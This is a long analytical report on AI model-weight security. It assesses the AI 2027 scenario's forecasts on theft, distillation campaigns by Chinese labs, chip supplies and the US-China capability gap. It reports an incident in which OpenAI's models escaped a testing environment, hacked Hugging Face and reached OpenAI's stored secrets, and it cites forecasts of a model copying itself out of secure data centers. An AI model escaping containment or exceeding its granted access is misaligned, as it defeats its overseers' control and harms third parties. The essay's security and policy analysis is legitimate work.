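For these scores, the experts imagined an average technology company with basic protection and counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. The scores are therefore not the odds of stealing the weights from a leading AI company. The report was more pessimistic about the most capable attackers. According to SecurityWeek, RAND concluded that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet from them.

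By July 2026, RAND thought most leading developers might already have the measures that its lower levels require for secrets, since these are close to ordinary good industry practice. The top two levels are much further off, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some of their measures might need government support and years of preparation. That fits poorly with Dean's table, in which OpenBrain goes from level 3 to level 5 for secrets in eight months. Dean would answer that OpenBrain has superhuman AI to do the surveillance and much of the security work.

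The companies have said less about their own security levels. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protection for its weights, designed to stop criminals and most other attackers but not states that specifically target the company. That is roughly the aim of SL3, and the announcement came a year and a half before the date Dean gives for OpenBrain reaching that level. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) is testimony to Congress for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It describes good security practices at length but does not assign any member a security level.

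Outsiders have been more critical. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a commission advising Congress on China that many American AI developers are "relative upstarts" with little experience of sophisticated espionage. Their business also depends on giving huge numbers of people access to their models.

An accident in the summer of 2026 gave the public a rare look at OpenAI's defenses. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, reported that OpenAI's models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, which hosts models for other developers. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the models also penetrated OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, a term that usually means passwords and access keys, not research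 methods. A company at SL3 should be able to contain an insider, and these models were in effect insiders, although reaching secrets is not the same as reaching the weights.

Dean's forecast that the leading company would be at SL3 by the end of 2026 is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. No one outside the companies can test it, and a company's claim to have met a standard is weak evidence of how well its defenses would withstand a real attacker.

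### Leaks and thefts on the public record

RAND's 2024 report counted one leading model that had certainly leaked irreversibly, Meta's language model LLaMA in March 2023, and arguably a second, from the French company Mistral in January 2024. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, one of whom passed them on, so neither case shows that a spy could steal weights from a company that was trying to keep them to itself.

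The known thefts from leading American companies are of information. In 2023, someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of its designs, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*. In 2024, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets. Aschenbrenner used the case to show how weak Google's security was. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Lohn mentions a leak of Anthropic's code in spring 2026. The leaked code included a routine for spoiling the training of models meant to copy Anthropic's product.

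No theft of a leading laboratory's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed as of December 2026. Lohn's testimony about how China acquires AI describes recruiting researchers, smuggling chips and distilling model outputs, but not stealing weights.

A theft of model weights could stay out of the news because the company didn't notice it, because the company or the government chose not to announce it, or because an intelligence agency wanted to protect the source that revealed it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by skilled, persistent attackers last for years before anyone finds them. American law does little to make companies disclose such cases. Lohn describes the incident-reporting rules in California and New York as generic, and proposes that a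 federal agency require AI companies to report breaches.

Suppose someone believed, before looking at the record, that there was a 30% chance that a state had already stolen a leading model. Finding no report of a theft should lower that belief to about 10% if three in four thefts would have become public by now, but only to about 24% if one in four would have. RAND's interviews suggest that one in four is closer to the truth. However, officials who want tighter controls on China have good reason to publicize a theft, and they have publicized the smuggling and the distillation.

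The years without a known theft are also a poor guide to the future, because China now has more reason to steal a model. Lohn says its reasons were limited until recently. Chinese companies mostly compete to spread cheap, adequate models widely, and Beijing blocks American AI services and worries about depending on foreign technology. A stolen model could also contain hidden behavior planted by its developer. But the best models now give an advantage in hacking, and some, like Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, were not available to the public. "If China wants to know what it is capable of," Lohn said, "they have to steal it."

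### Whether AI hacking helps thieves or guards

Attackers and defenders can now both use AI. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small company network, a 32-step task that the institute estimated would take people 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and the network was weakly defended.

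Eight months later, the AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated network, with stronger security controls and no way in deliberately left by its designers. Both of OpenAI's Astra models compromised it in every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 worth of computing.

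The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The first caveat hardly matters for theft by a state, which would use its own model or a stolen one and have no safeguards to get around. The lack of a security team matters a great deal, because a theft of weights has to continue for days or weeks after the break-in, while people and monitoring software look for signs of it.

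Results on real software and hardware are less one-sided. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra solved 39% of Irregular's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

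Dean forecast slightly slower progress than has occurred. He predicted that OpenBrain's best internal model would complete every task in Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions, by December 2026. Meserole told Congress that Mythos had done so by April. The comparison is loose, because Dean also required that the AI cost no more than a human expert and allowed it up to ten tries.

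Meserole saw Mythos as part of a trend that had been visible for nearly two years. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's main authority on computer security, used stronger language in December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

These results also undermine the security levels themselves, because RAND defines attackers by their money and people. If a model can do for $50 part of what once took a skilled team, a criminal group can attempt what only a state could before. Defenses that met SL3 in 2024 would no longer meet it in 2026 unless the company improved them. OpenBrain's move from SL2 to SL3 is therefore harder than it looks in Dean's table, since attackers are also becoming more capable.

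Officials and researchers disagree about whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders more. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre thought attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could. Software companies were issuing a record number of fixes, but attacks had not yet risen to match. By November, the agency had seen a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, all exploiting familiar weaknesses, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

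Lohn thinks it is still unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. AI can find a flaw and write the fix, but someone has to install it on machines that may be hard to restart, and a bad fix can crash them. Attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime. AI could also correct the careless mistakes behind most major past break-ins. Meserole expects organizations with weak defenses to suffer most.

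A leading AI company is better placed to defend itself than the hospitals and local governments Meserole has in mind. It has plenty of money, and it can use its newest model to look for flaws in its own systems before anyone else has a model as good. Lohn estimates that Chinese models have tended to lag by about half a year. If that holds for hacking, Chinese intelligence would have something like Astra around the middle of 2027, and American companies have until then to find the flaws Astra can find. The advantage may be smaller than that. The AI Security Institute found that freely downloadable models had narrowed the gap in hacking skill, which was 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests, although it did not assume they would match the latest jumps as quickly. Chinese hackers have also used American models directly, including one who, according to Lohn, ran a series of attacks with Anthropic's.

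A model used to guard the weights could also steal them. Dean estimates the chance that OpenBrain's best model could copy itself out of the company's data centers at 4% in August 2027 and 30% by December, even with security at SL5. In the second poll, participants thought a model would have an even chance of escaping from an SL4 data center once it could do hacking work that takes a top team most of a year. OpenAI's accident happened long before any model was that capable, but it began in a testing environment, not an SL4 data center.

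For now, attackers seem to be gaining more than defenders, at least in finding ways into a network. They may still be unable to steal a file of several terabytes, because a company can limit how fast data leaves its network.

### Upload limits

The arithmetic of an upload limit is simple. The time needed to copy a model out equals the size of its file divided by the rate at which the company lets data leave:

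time = file size ÷ permitted rate

In *AI 2027*, copying Agent-3's 10 terabytes would take more than three months, so OpenBrain's transfer limit must be at most 3.3 terabytes a month. That is about 10 megabits per second, slower than many home internet connections. The table below shows how long other files would take to copy at that limit and two others.

| File size | At 1 terabyte a month | At 3.3 terabytes a month | At 5 terabytes a month |
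|---|---|---|---|
| 10 terabytes (Agent-3) | 10 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 5 terabytes | 5 months | 6 weeks | 1 month |
| 3 terabytes (the stolen Agent-2) | 3 months | 4 weeks | 18 days |
| 1 terabyte | 1 month | 9 days | 6 days |

Such a limit hardly hinders OpenBrain because text takes up so little space. At six bytes a word, 10 megabits per second carries about 200,000 words a second, enough for a company whose researchers are the model's only users. A company that sells its model to hundreds of millions of people has to let far more data out, so a limit this tight would be hard to keep after the model's release. Anthropic included limits of this kind in its May 2025 measures and described the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender.

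A limit on how fast data can leave the company's network slows weight theft but does not make it impossible. It works only if the company notices the intruder before the copy is complete and the intruder can't loosen the limit. It also applies only to weights sent over a network.

Dean's own figures show the protection fading. The leading model's file grows from 4 terabytes at the end of 2025 to 10 in April 2027, then shrinks to 5 by December 2027 as automated research finds more efficient designs. Under OpenBrain's limit, the better and more dangerous model of December would take half as long to steal as Agent-3. To keep the same protection, OpenBrain would have to halve the limit. (Two of the rates in Dean's table don't match the two-month definition. A thief who wanted 8 terabytes in two months would need 4 terabytes a month in December 2026, not 2.5, and for 4 terabytes in December 2025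 the rate would be 2, not 1.)

### Why China steals only once

After *AI 2027* came out, a reader called it naive to think that China could take the weights only once or twice. One of the scenario's authors replied that a second theft, of Agent-3 or Agent-4, was very plausible and that the choice had been "a toss up". The author remembered two main reasons for leaving it out. The first was that OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and slower. The second was that China was only two or three months behind through 2027, so another theft would not have been worth it.

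Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the scenario before its release, thought a second theft more likely than not. He had become less confident in upload limits because developers were building smaller models and relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practicing tasks and receiving scores. He also thought a thief could compress a model further than he had once believed. He expected China to take at least what reinforcement learning had added to Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights.

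The author's second reason depends on the first. Stealing a model helps only if the theft takes less time than building an equally good one. In August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind but progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, so it would need about four months to match OpenBrain's current model. If a theft takes more than three months, it saves DeepCent less than one month, and the author is right that it is hardly worth the risk. If the file is 3 terabytes instead of 10, the theft takes four weeks and saves DeepCent three months, which is longer than the two-month lead in the story. Greenblatt's doubt about file sizes therefore undermines both reasons.

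Greenblatt also explained why there can't be many thefts in this scenario. OpenBrain builds only three main models before December 2027, when it reaches SL5, so even two thefts would mean China took two of the three. Operations that last months can happen only a few times before AI becomes very powerful. He found SL5 by that date "vaguely plausible", given how much of the security work AI would be doing. If takeoff were slower, China would have time for more attempts, but OpenBrain would also have more time to prepare.

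Even good defenses can fail against repeated attempts. Dean defines a company at SL4 as having a 95% chance of stopping each standard operation by a state. If the attempts were independent, at least one of 14 would more likely than not succeed. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 such operations a year, so 14 against the most valuable target in the world seem a modest number. Real attempts are not independent, because a company learns from the ones it catches, though not from the ones it misses.

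The story has only one theft mainly because OpenBrain notices it, which leads the company to tighten its connections and the government to send help. In the second poll, respondents put the odds that the government would learn of such a theft within a month at slightly below even. If it didn't, the connections would stay open, the spies would stay in place, and China could take Agent-3 the same way it took Agent-2.

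## What a stolen or imitated model gives a rival with fewer chips

Whether China would risk a second theft depends partly on what it gained from the first. A thief can run a stolen model, train it further or use it to do AI research. Running a few copies takes very few chips, but training and research take a great many, so a chip shortage restricts those two uses far more.

### Running the model and training it further

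Dean expects the leading model of early 2027 to have about 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Compressed to four bits each, they would fill 5 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has about 90 gigabytes, so 60 could hold the model and leave room for a dozen or so copies to work at once. Any government could find 60 chips, however strict the export controls. That would be enough for a small team of hackers or weapons scientists, but far too little to serve a whole economy.

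A rival that steals a model's weights can train the model further without repeating the work the leader has already done. Dean estimates that Agent-2 takes 2 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations to train. Suppose DeepCent had the equivalent of 6 million H100s, which is 10% of the world's stock in Dean's forecast for the spring and summer of 2027, and used a quarter of them for training at 40% of their rated speed. It would need about 13 months to train a model like Agent-2 from scratch, and the theft saves it that time. But OpenBrain then uses another 10²⁸ operations on Agent-3. DeepCent would still need more than six months to do that much extra training on its stolen copy.

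DeepCent would also need training data. In AI 2027, OpenBrain pays billions of dollars for recordings of people working through long tasks, and stealing the weights wouldn't give DeepCent those recordings. DeepCent could partly make up for this by having the stolen model write new training examples, a form of distillation that no company could stop by closing an account.

OpenBrain trains Agent-2 continuously and updates its weights every day, so the copy China steals is a single day's version and starts to go out of date immediately.

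### The same model with half the chips

Dean's figures also show how a shortage of chips would slow a thief's research. In early 2027 the leading company has the equivalent of 7 million H100s. It uses 6% of them to run 300,000 copies of its model as researchers, 14% for experiments and 20% to serve customers. Most of the rest goes to training and generating training data. Suppose a rival steals the same model but has the equivalent of only 3.5 million H100s, and each experiment takes 1,000 of them for a week. If both companies use 14% of their chips for experiments, the leader can run 980 experiments a week and the rival 490.

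| | Leader | Rival that divides its chips the same way | Rival that runs as many copies as the leader | Rival that serves no customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies doing research | 300,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| Chips for experiments | 980,000 | 490,000 | 280,000 | 1,190,000 |
| Experiments a week | 980 | 490 | 280 | 1,190 |

In the third case, the rival moves chips from experiments to running more copies. It matches the leader's 300,000 researchers, but its researchers can run less than a third as many experiments. This is a bad trade if experiments are the bottleneck, as both Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project believe.

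If the rival stops serving customers and uses the freed chips for experiments, it runs more experiments with half the compute than a leader that still serves its own customers. A state project that doesn't need revenue could do this at once. The leader could do the same and run 2,380 experiments a week, but it would lose the income that helps pay for its chips.

The rival's chips may be harder to use. RAND published Heim's estimate that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. The larger cluster would use more electricity, and engineers would have more trouble getting so many chips to work together.

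In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and moves at half its pace, as if progress were proportional to compute. But researchers usually try their most promising ideas first, so the leader should learn less from the second half of its experiments than from the first. A rival with half the chips should therefore move at somewhat more than half the leader's pace.

A rival that makes algorithmic progress at half OpenBrain's pace can still be only weeks behind. OpenBrain's research multiplier is 4 in March 2027, 10 in June and 25 in August. If it rises smoothly in between, OpenBrain makes about 68 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress from March through August. At half the pace, DeepCent makes 34 months' worth, a level OpenBrain reached in mid-July. DeepCent would be about seven weeks behind at the end of August, close to the two months in the story. If it had run the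 stolen Agent-2 without improving it, its model would be more than five years of ordinary research behind OpenBrain's.

### The distillation campaigns

There is no public evidence that a Chinese lab has used stolen weights in any of these ways. There is much more evidence of distillation. Anthropic's complaint about thousands of fraudulent accounts was not the only one. According to Lohn, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had also accused China of training models on their outputs by April 2026. Anthropic also cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" that the country's labs depend on.

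The fullest official account is a September 2026 warning from the U.S. agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

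The companies reached the models through cloud providers, shared premium subscriptions and a gray market of resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They collected the models' reasoning steps as well as their answers. Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. MiniMax also used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to write its own software. Using an American model this way can speed up a Chinese lab's work even if the lab never trains on the model's answers.

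The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, but part of their evidence can't be right as written. They list the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, and the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the models on the list. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The mistake doesn't undermine the claim that large distillation campaigns took place, but it is a reason to be cautious about how much those campaigns contributed to any particular model.

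The American government began responding before the September warning. By May 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had published a memo on distillation attacks, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill to address them. Lohn told Congress's advisory commission that it was unclear whether existing laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage covered the practice. The agencies advise companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful.

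### How much a model learns from another's answers

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents. The experiments in the article are small and aim at particular skills. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to improve how smaller Qwen models perform in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used plans written by GPT-4o to teach a small model to coordinate AI agents on programming problems.

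A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies short of chips because they can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question, then train their own models on it repeatedly. Reuters describes distillation as a way to preserve selected skills in cheaper systems. It cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the student model still needs a lot of compute.

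The American agencies list similarly specific targets, including software engineering, mathematics, legal work and customer service. If imitating a model on a few subjects gave a student the rest of the model's abilities, the companies would have less reason to collect examples skill by skill. A student should therefore do better on tasks like those in its training examples than on unfamiliar ones. Learning from reasoning steps may help it apply a method to new problems, which would explain why distillers want them. But the gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks is inferred from what the companies collect, which doesn't show how large the gap is.

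The volume of data also suggests that distillation makes a limited contribution. Dean guesses that OpenAI generated about 35 trillion tokens of training data from its own models in 2024. Even 35 billion tokens taken from American companies would be a thousandth of that. The Chinese labs must get most of their training data elsewhere, although a few well-chosen examples can be valuable late in training.

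In July 2026, American officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some distillation could be intellectual-property theft. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

People also disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The same US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Counts of tokens or fake accounts can't settle the question, because they measure how hard a company tried to copy a model rather than how much it learned. Someone would have to train the same model with and without answers from American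 models and compare the results on new kinds of tasks.

The second view fits the evidence better. DeepSeek has invented useful network designs, which it couldn't have copied from another model's answers. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs. Distillation may well explain how Chinese labs acquire particular skills so soon after American ones, but probably not how they became good enough to use the data.

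### How many chips China has

A student model still needs chips, and estimates of China's supply vary widely. In *AI 2027*, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States hosted about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, with China in second place. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites shares of about 70% for the United States and 15% for China.

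Later estimates differ mostly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, a smaller share than any one of the top American cloud companies. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and puts the total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is 14% of the roughly 20 million worldwide, with a range of 9% to 24%.

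China therefore depends heavily on American chips that Washington doesn't want it to have. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that Chinese companies get 24% of their AI compute by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centers and 22% from smuggled chips (정, 2026, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존*). Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, also puts the combined share at almost half.

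In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips reached China, including through university purchases and shipments via third countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips smuggled through Malaysia. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies about 1 million H100s' worth of smuggled chips, but the total may be larger. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) calculate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, which would be 1.5 to 2 million H100s' worth at Dean's estimates of power use.

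China's own chips can't yet replace these. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) cites market figures showing that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, compared with Nvidia's 678,000. But worldwide, Huawei produces only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia, and Epoch AI thinks that could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory. The gap is wider worldwide because Nvidia sells most of its chips, and all of its best ones, outside China.

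American companies have grown about as fast as Dean expected. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of the year.

| | *AI 2027* and its supplements | Estimates from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's compute at the end of 2026, in H100s | 4.8 million | 4.6 million |
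| China's compute at the end of 2027, in H100s | 12 to 13 million | 8.8 million, if earlier trends had continued |
| Leading American company's power at the end of 2026 | 6 gigawatts | 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Leading American company's spending on compute in 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion for OpenAI |

The figures for China in the last column come from the Institute for Progress. Dean's forecast has been very accurate so far, but it probably gives China too much compute in 2027. America has also begun to restrict one source of compute that the estimates include, which is renting from overseas data centers. In November 2026 the Commerce Department ruled that these data centers need permission to rent a Chinese company more than about 750 H100s' worth of compute. Existing suppliers have until February 2027 to get permission or stop. Before the rule, the Institute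 for Progress expected China's rented compute to reach 2.8 million H100s' worth by the end of 2027. Without any rented compute, China would have 6 million, or about 6% of the 100 million that Dean expects worldwide.

The rule also gives some evidence on the dispute over distillation. 정 reports that Z.AI is having trouble developing a model planned for November. Moonshot expects that losing its overseas compute would stretch the time between its major models from six months to more than a year. If copying American answers were enough to keep up, losing chips shouldn't slow Moonshot so much. The company has an interest in making the rule look harmful to its business, but its forecast fits Anthropic's view that distillation requires a minimum amount of compute.

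Smuggling matters even more for the balance of new chips. Astral Codex Ten cites an earlier projection by the Institute for Progress that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. Large legal sales could have cut the ratio to about two. Lohn testified in April that China had bought none of the chips that Washington had newly allowed it to buy, apparently because Beijing wanted companies to use domestic ones.

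### No sign of a single national project

If China steals a model, the compute available to a single project matters more than the country's total. In *AI 2027*, a group led by DeepCent has almost half of China's compute by mid-2026, and more than 80% of new chips go to one site.

Public evidence up to December 2026 suggests that China has not pooled its chips in one project. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI and others still train competing models and look for chips separately. Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that DeepSeek plans its own data center in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 Huawei chips. Even if each chip were as good as an H100, the site would have less than 4% of China's compute. The government directs much of the country's data center construction, but Tao describes that construction as spread across regions. A secret project could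 exist, but one that used half the country's chips would be hard to hide while so many companies complained of shortages.

This greatly affects the value of a stolen model. Suppose the best-equipped Chinese lab had a fifth of the country's 4.6 million H100 equivalents, or 920,000. It would then have about an eighth of the leader's compute, instead of half as in the earlier example. With the same model and the same division of chips, it could run about 39,000 copies and 130 experiments a week, compared with the leader's 300,000 copies and 980 experiments. It might still use the model well for hacking, but it would have little chance of keeping up in research.

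Beijing could order companies to pool their chips after a theft, but it couldn't easily use all of them. A company can use rented chips in Malaysia to train a distilled model that it will sell openly, but running stolen weights there is risky because the data center's owner or American intelligence might notice, and Washington could cut off access. Without the rented chips, China's usable supply would fall from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s to about 3.6 million. Moving the rest into one secure project would take time, as it does in the story, and the stolen model would go out of date in the meantime.

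### Whether China still needs to steal

Chinese companies can get much of what they want from AI by distilling the American models on sale, without stealing weights. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that some Chinese military researchers had also trained defense systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Distillation is less risky than theft. A company that gets caught may lose its accounts, but it can open more, and it may not have broken any law.

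A company can imitate only models it can get answers from. The models that the agencies list for DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun were all available to customers. For models that companies hold back, such as Mythos Preview or the fictional Agent-2, theft is the main way for a rival to get their abilities without building an equal model.

A company can weaken its own secrecy by selling a smaller version of a model it keeps private. OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 to itself but in July 2027 releases Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much to use and is still better than the company's typical employee. DeepCent could gain some of Agent-3's skills by distilling Agent-3-mini, but it would get them months after OpenBrain did and would not get Agent-3's full research ability.

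China therefore has more reason to steal weights as the gap between internal and released models widens. American efforts to stop distillation add to that reason, because they take away a cheaper and safer way to keep up. If those efforts succeed before companies can protect their weights against a state, they may make attempted theft more likely.

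## How long leads have lasted so far

No theft of a leading lab's weights has been publicly confirmed, so the gap between American and Chinese models up to late 2026 shows how close China can stay by other means, including distillation. Published estimates of the gap range from about one to 14 months. They vary partly because the gap has changed over time, but much of the variation comes from differences in how people measure it.

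### The seven-month figure and later estimates

In early 2026, the most frequently quoted figure for the lead of American models over Chinese ones was seven months. It comes from Epoch AI, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. For each day from 2023 to late 2025, Epoch took the best Chinese model available and found the last date when the best American model had scored no higher, treating scores within a point of each other as equal. The gap between the two dates averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

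In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because most leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. But the drop from seven months to four is misleading, because the newer method counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. When Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher, the gap was six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, and Epoch AI found that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

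The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. It uses a method from school examinations, in which a model's chance of solving a task depends on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI estimates both quantities from many models' results and gives equal weight to each field it tests. In April, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. The strongest model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

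By June the gap was smaller. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model matched GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and in hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

On July 16, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of building web pages. Other assessments still found a gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) used Epoch's index to estimate that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Interconnects put the gap at three to five months, down from a disputed estimate of six to nine. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Clark (2026) noted in *Import AI 465* that the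 institute's study covered hacking rather than general ability.

The gap therefore shrank between spring and July 2026, probably by two or three months. It had not shrunk steadily before then. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model, and Google released the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro.

The trend since July is less clear. On October 28 the testing company Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index, which averages nine tests using weights the company chooses. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, had 46. In the previous version, the best open model had been only 3 points behind the leader. But the company had changed the tests, so the wider gap doesn't show that China fell further behind,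 and the scores don't convert directly into months. American companies released more strong models in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, so the gap may have stopped shrinking.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the lead disagree partly because they start counting from different dates. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and on Epoch's index no American model clearly beat it until Gemini 3 Pro in November. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 in April 2026, eight and a half months after GPT-5's release but only five months after Gemini 3 Pro did. Epoch counts from the later date, while CAISI counts from the earlier one in its comparison with GPT-5. This alone could explain most of the difference between their estimates that spring.

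The choice of benchmark matters as much. scaling01 put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's. Short coding tasks and tests of AI agents, which were among Kimi K3's strengths, made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time. Kimi K3 was much weaker in mathematics, where it scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

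Leads in hacking ability are hard to express in months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts. By that measure, it was three months behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the attack. But Kimi K3 reached only step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test, it never managed the most serious kind of break-in, while those models managed it in about 20 of 41 cases.

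Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, which makes it look better than it is at other work. V4 Pro is about two months behind according to DeepSeek's own results, and eight according to CAISI's. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

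Artificial Analysis's new index supports the same conclusion, because 60% of its weight now comes from private tests or tests with hidden answers. The evidence is weaker, though, because the company also gave more weight to realistic work by AI agents. 杨 also reports an exception. On a new coding test in which maintainers of real software judge whether they would accept a model's changes, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%.

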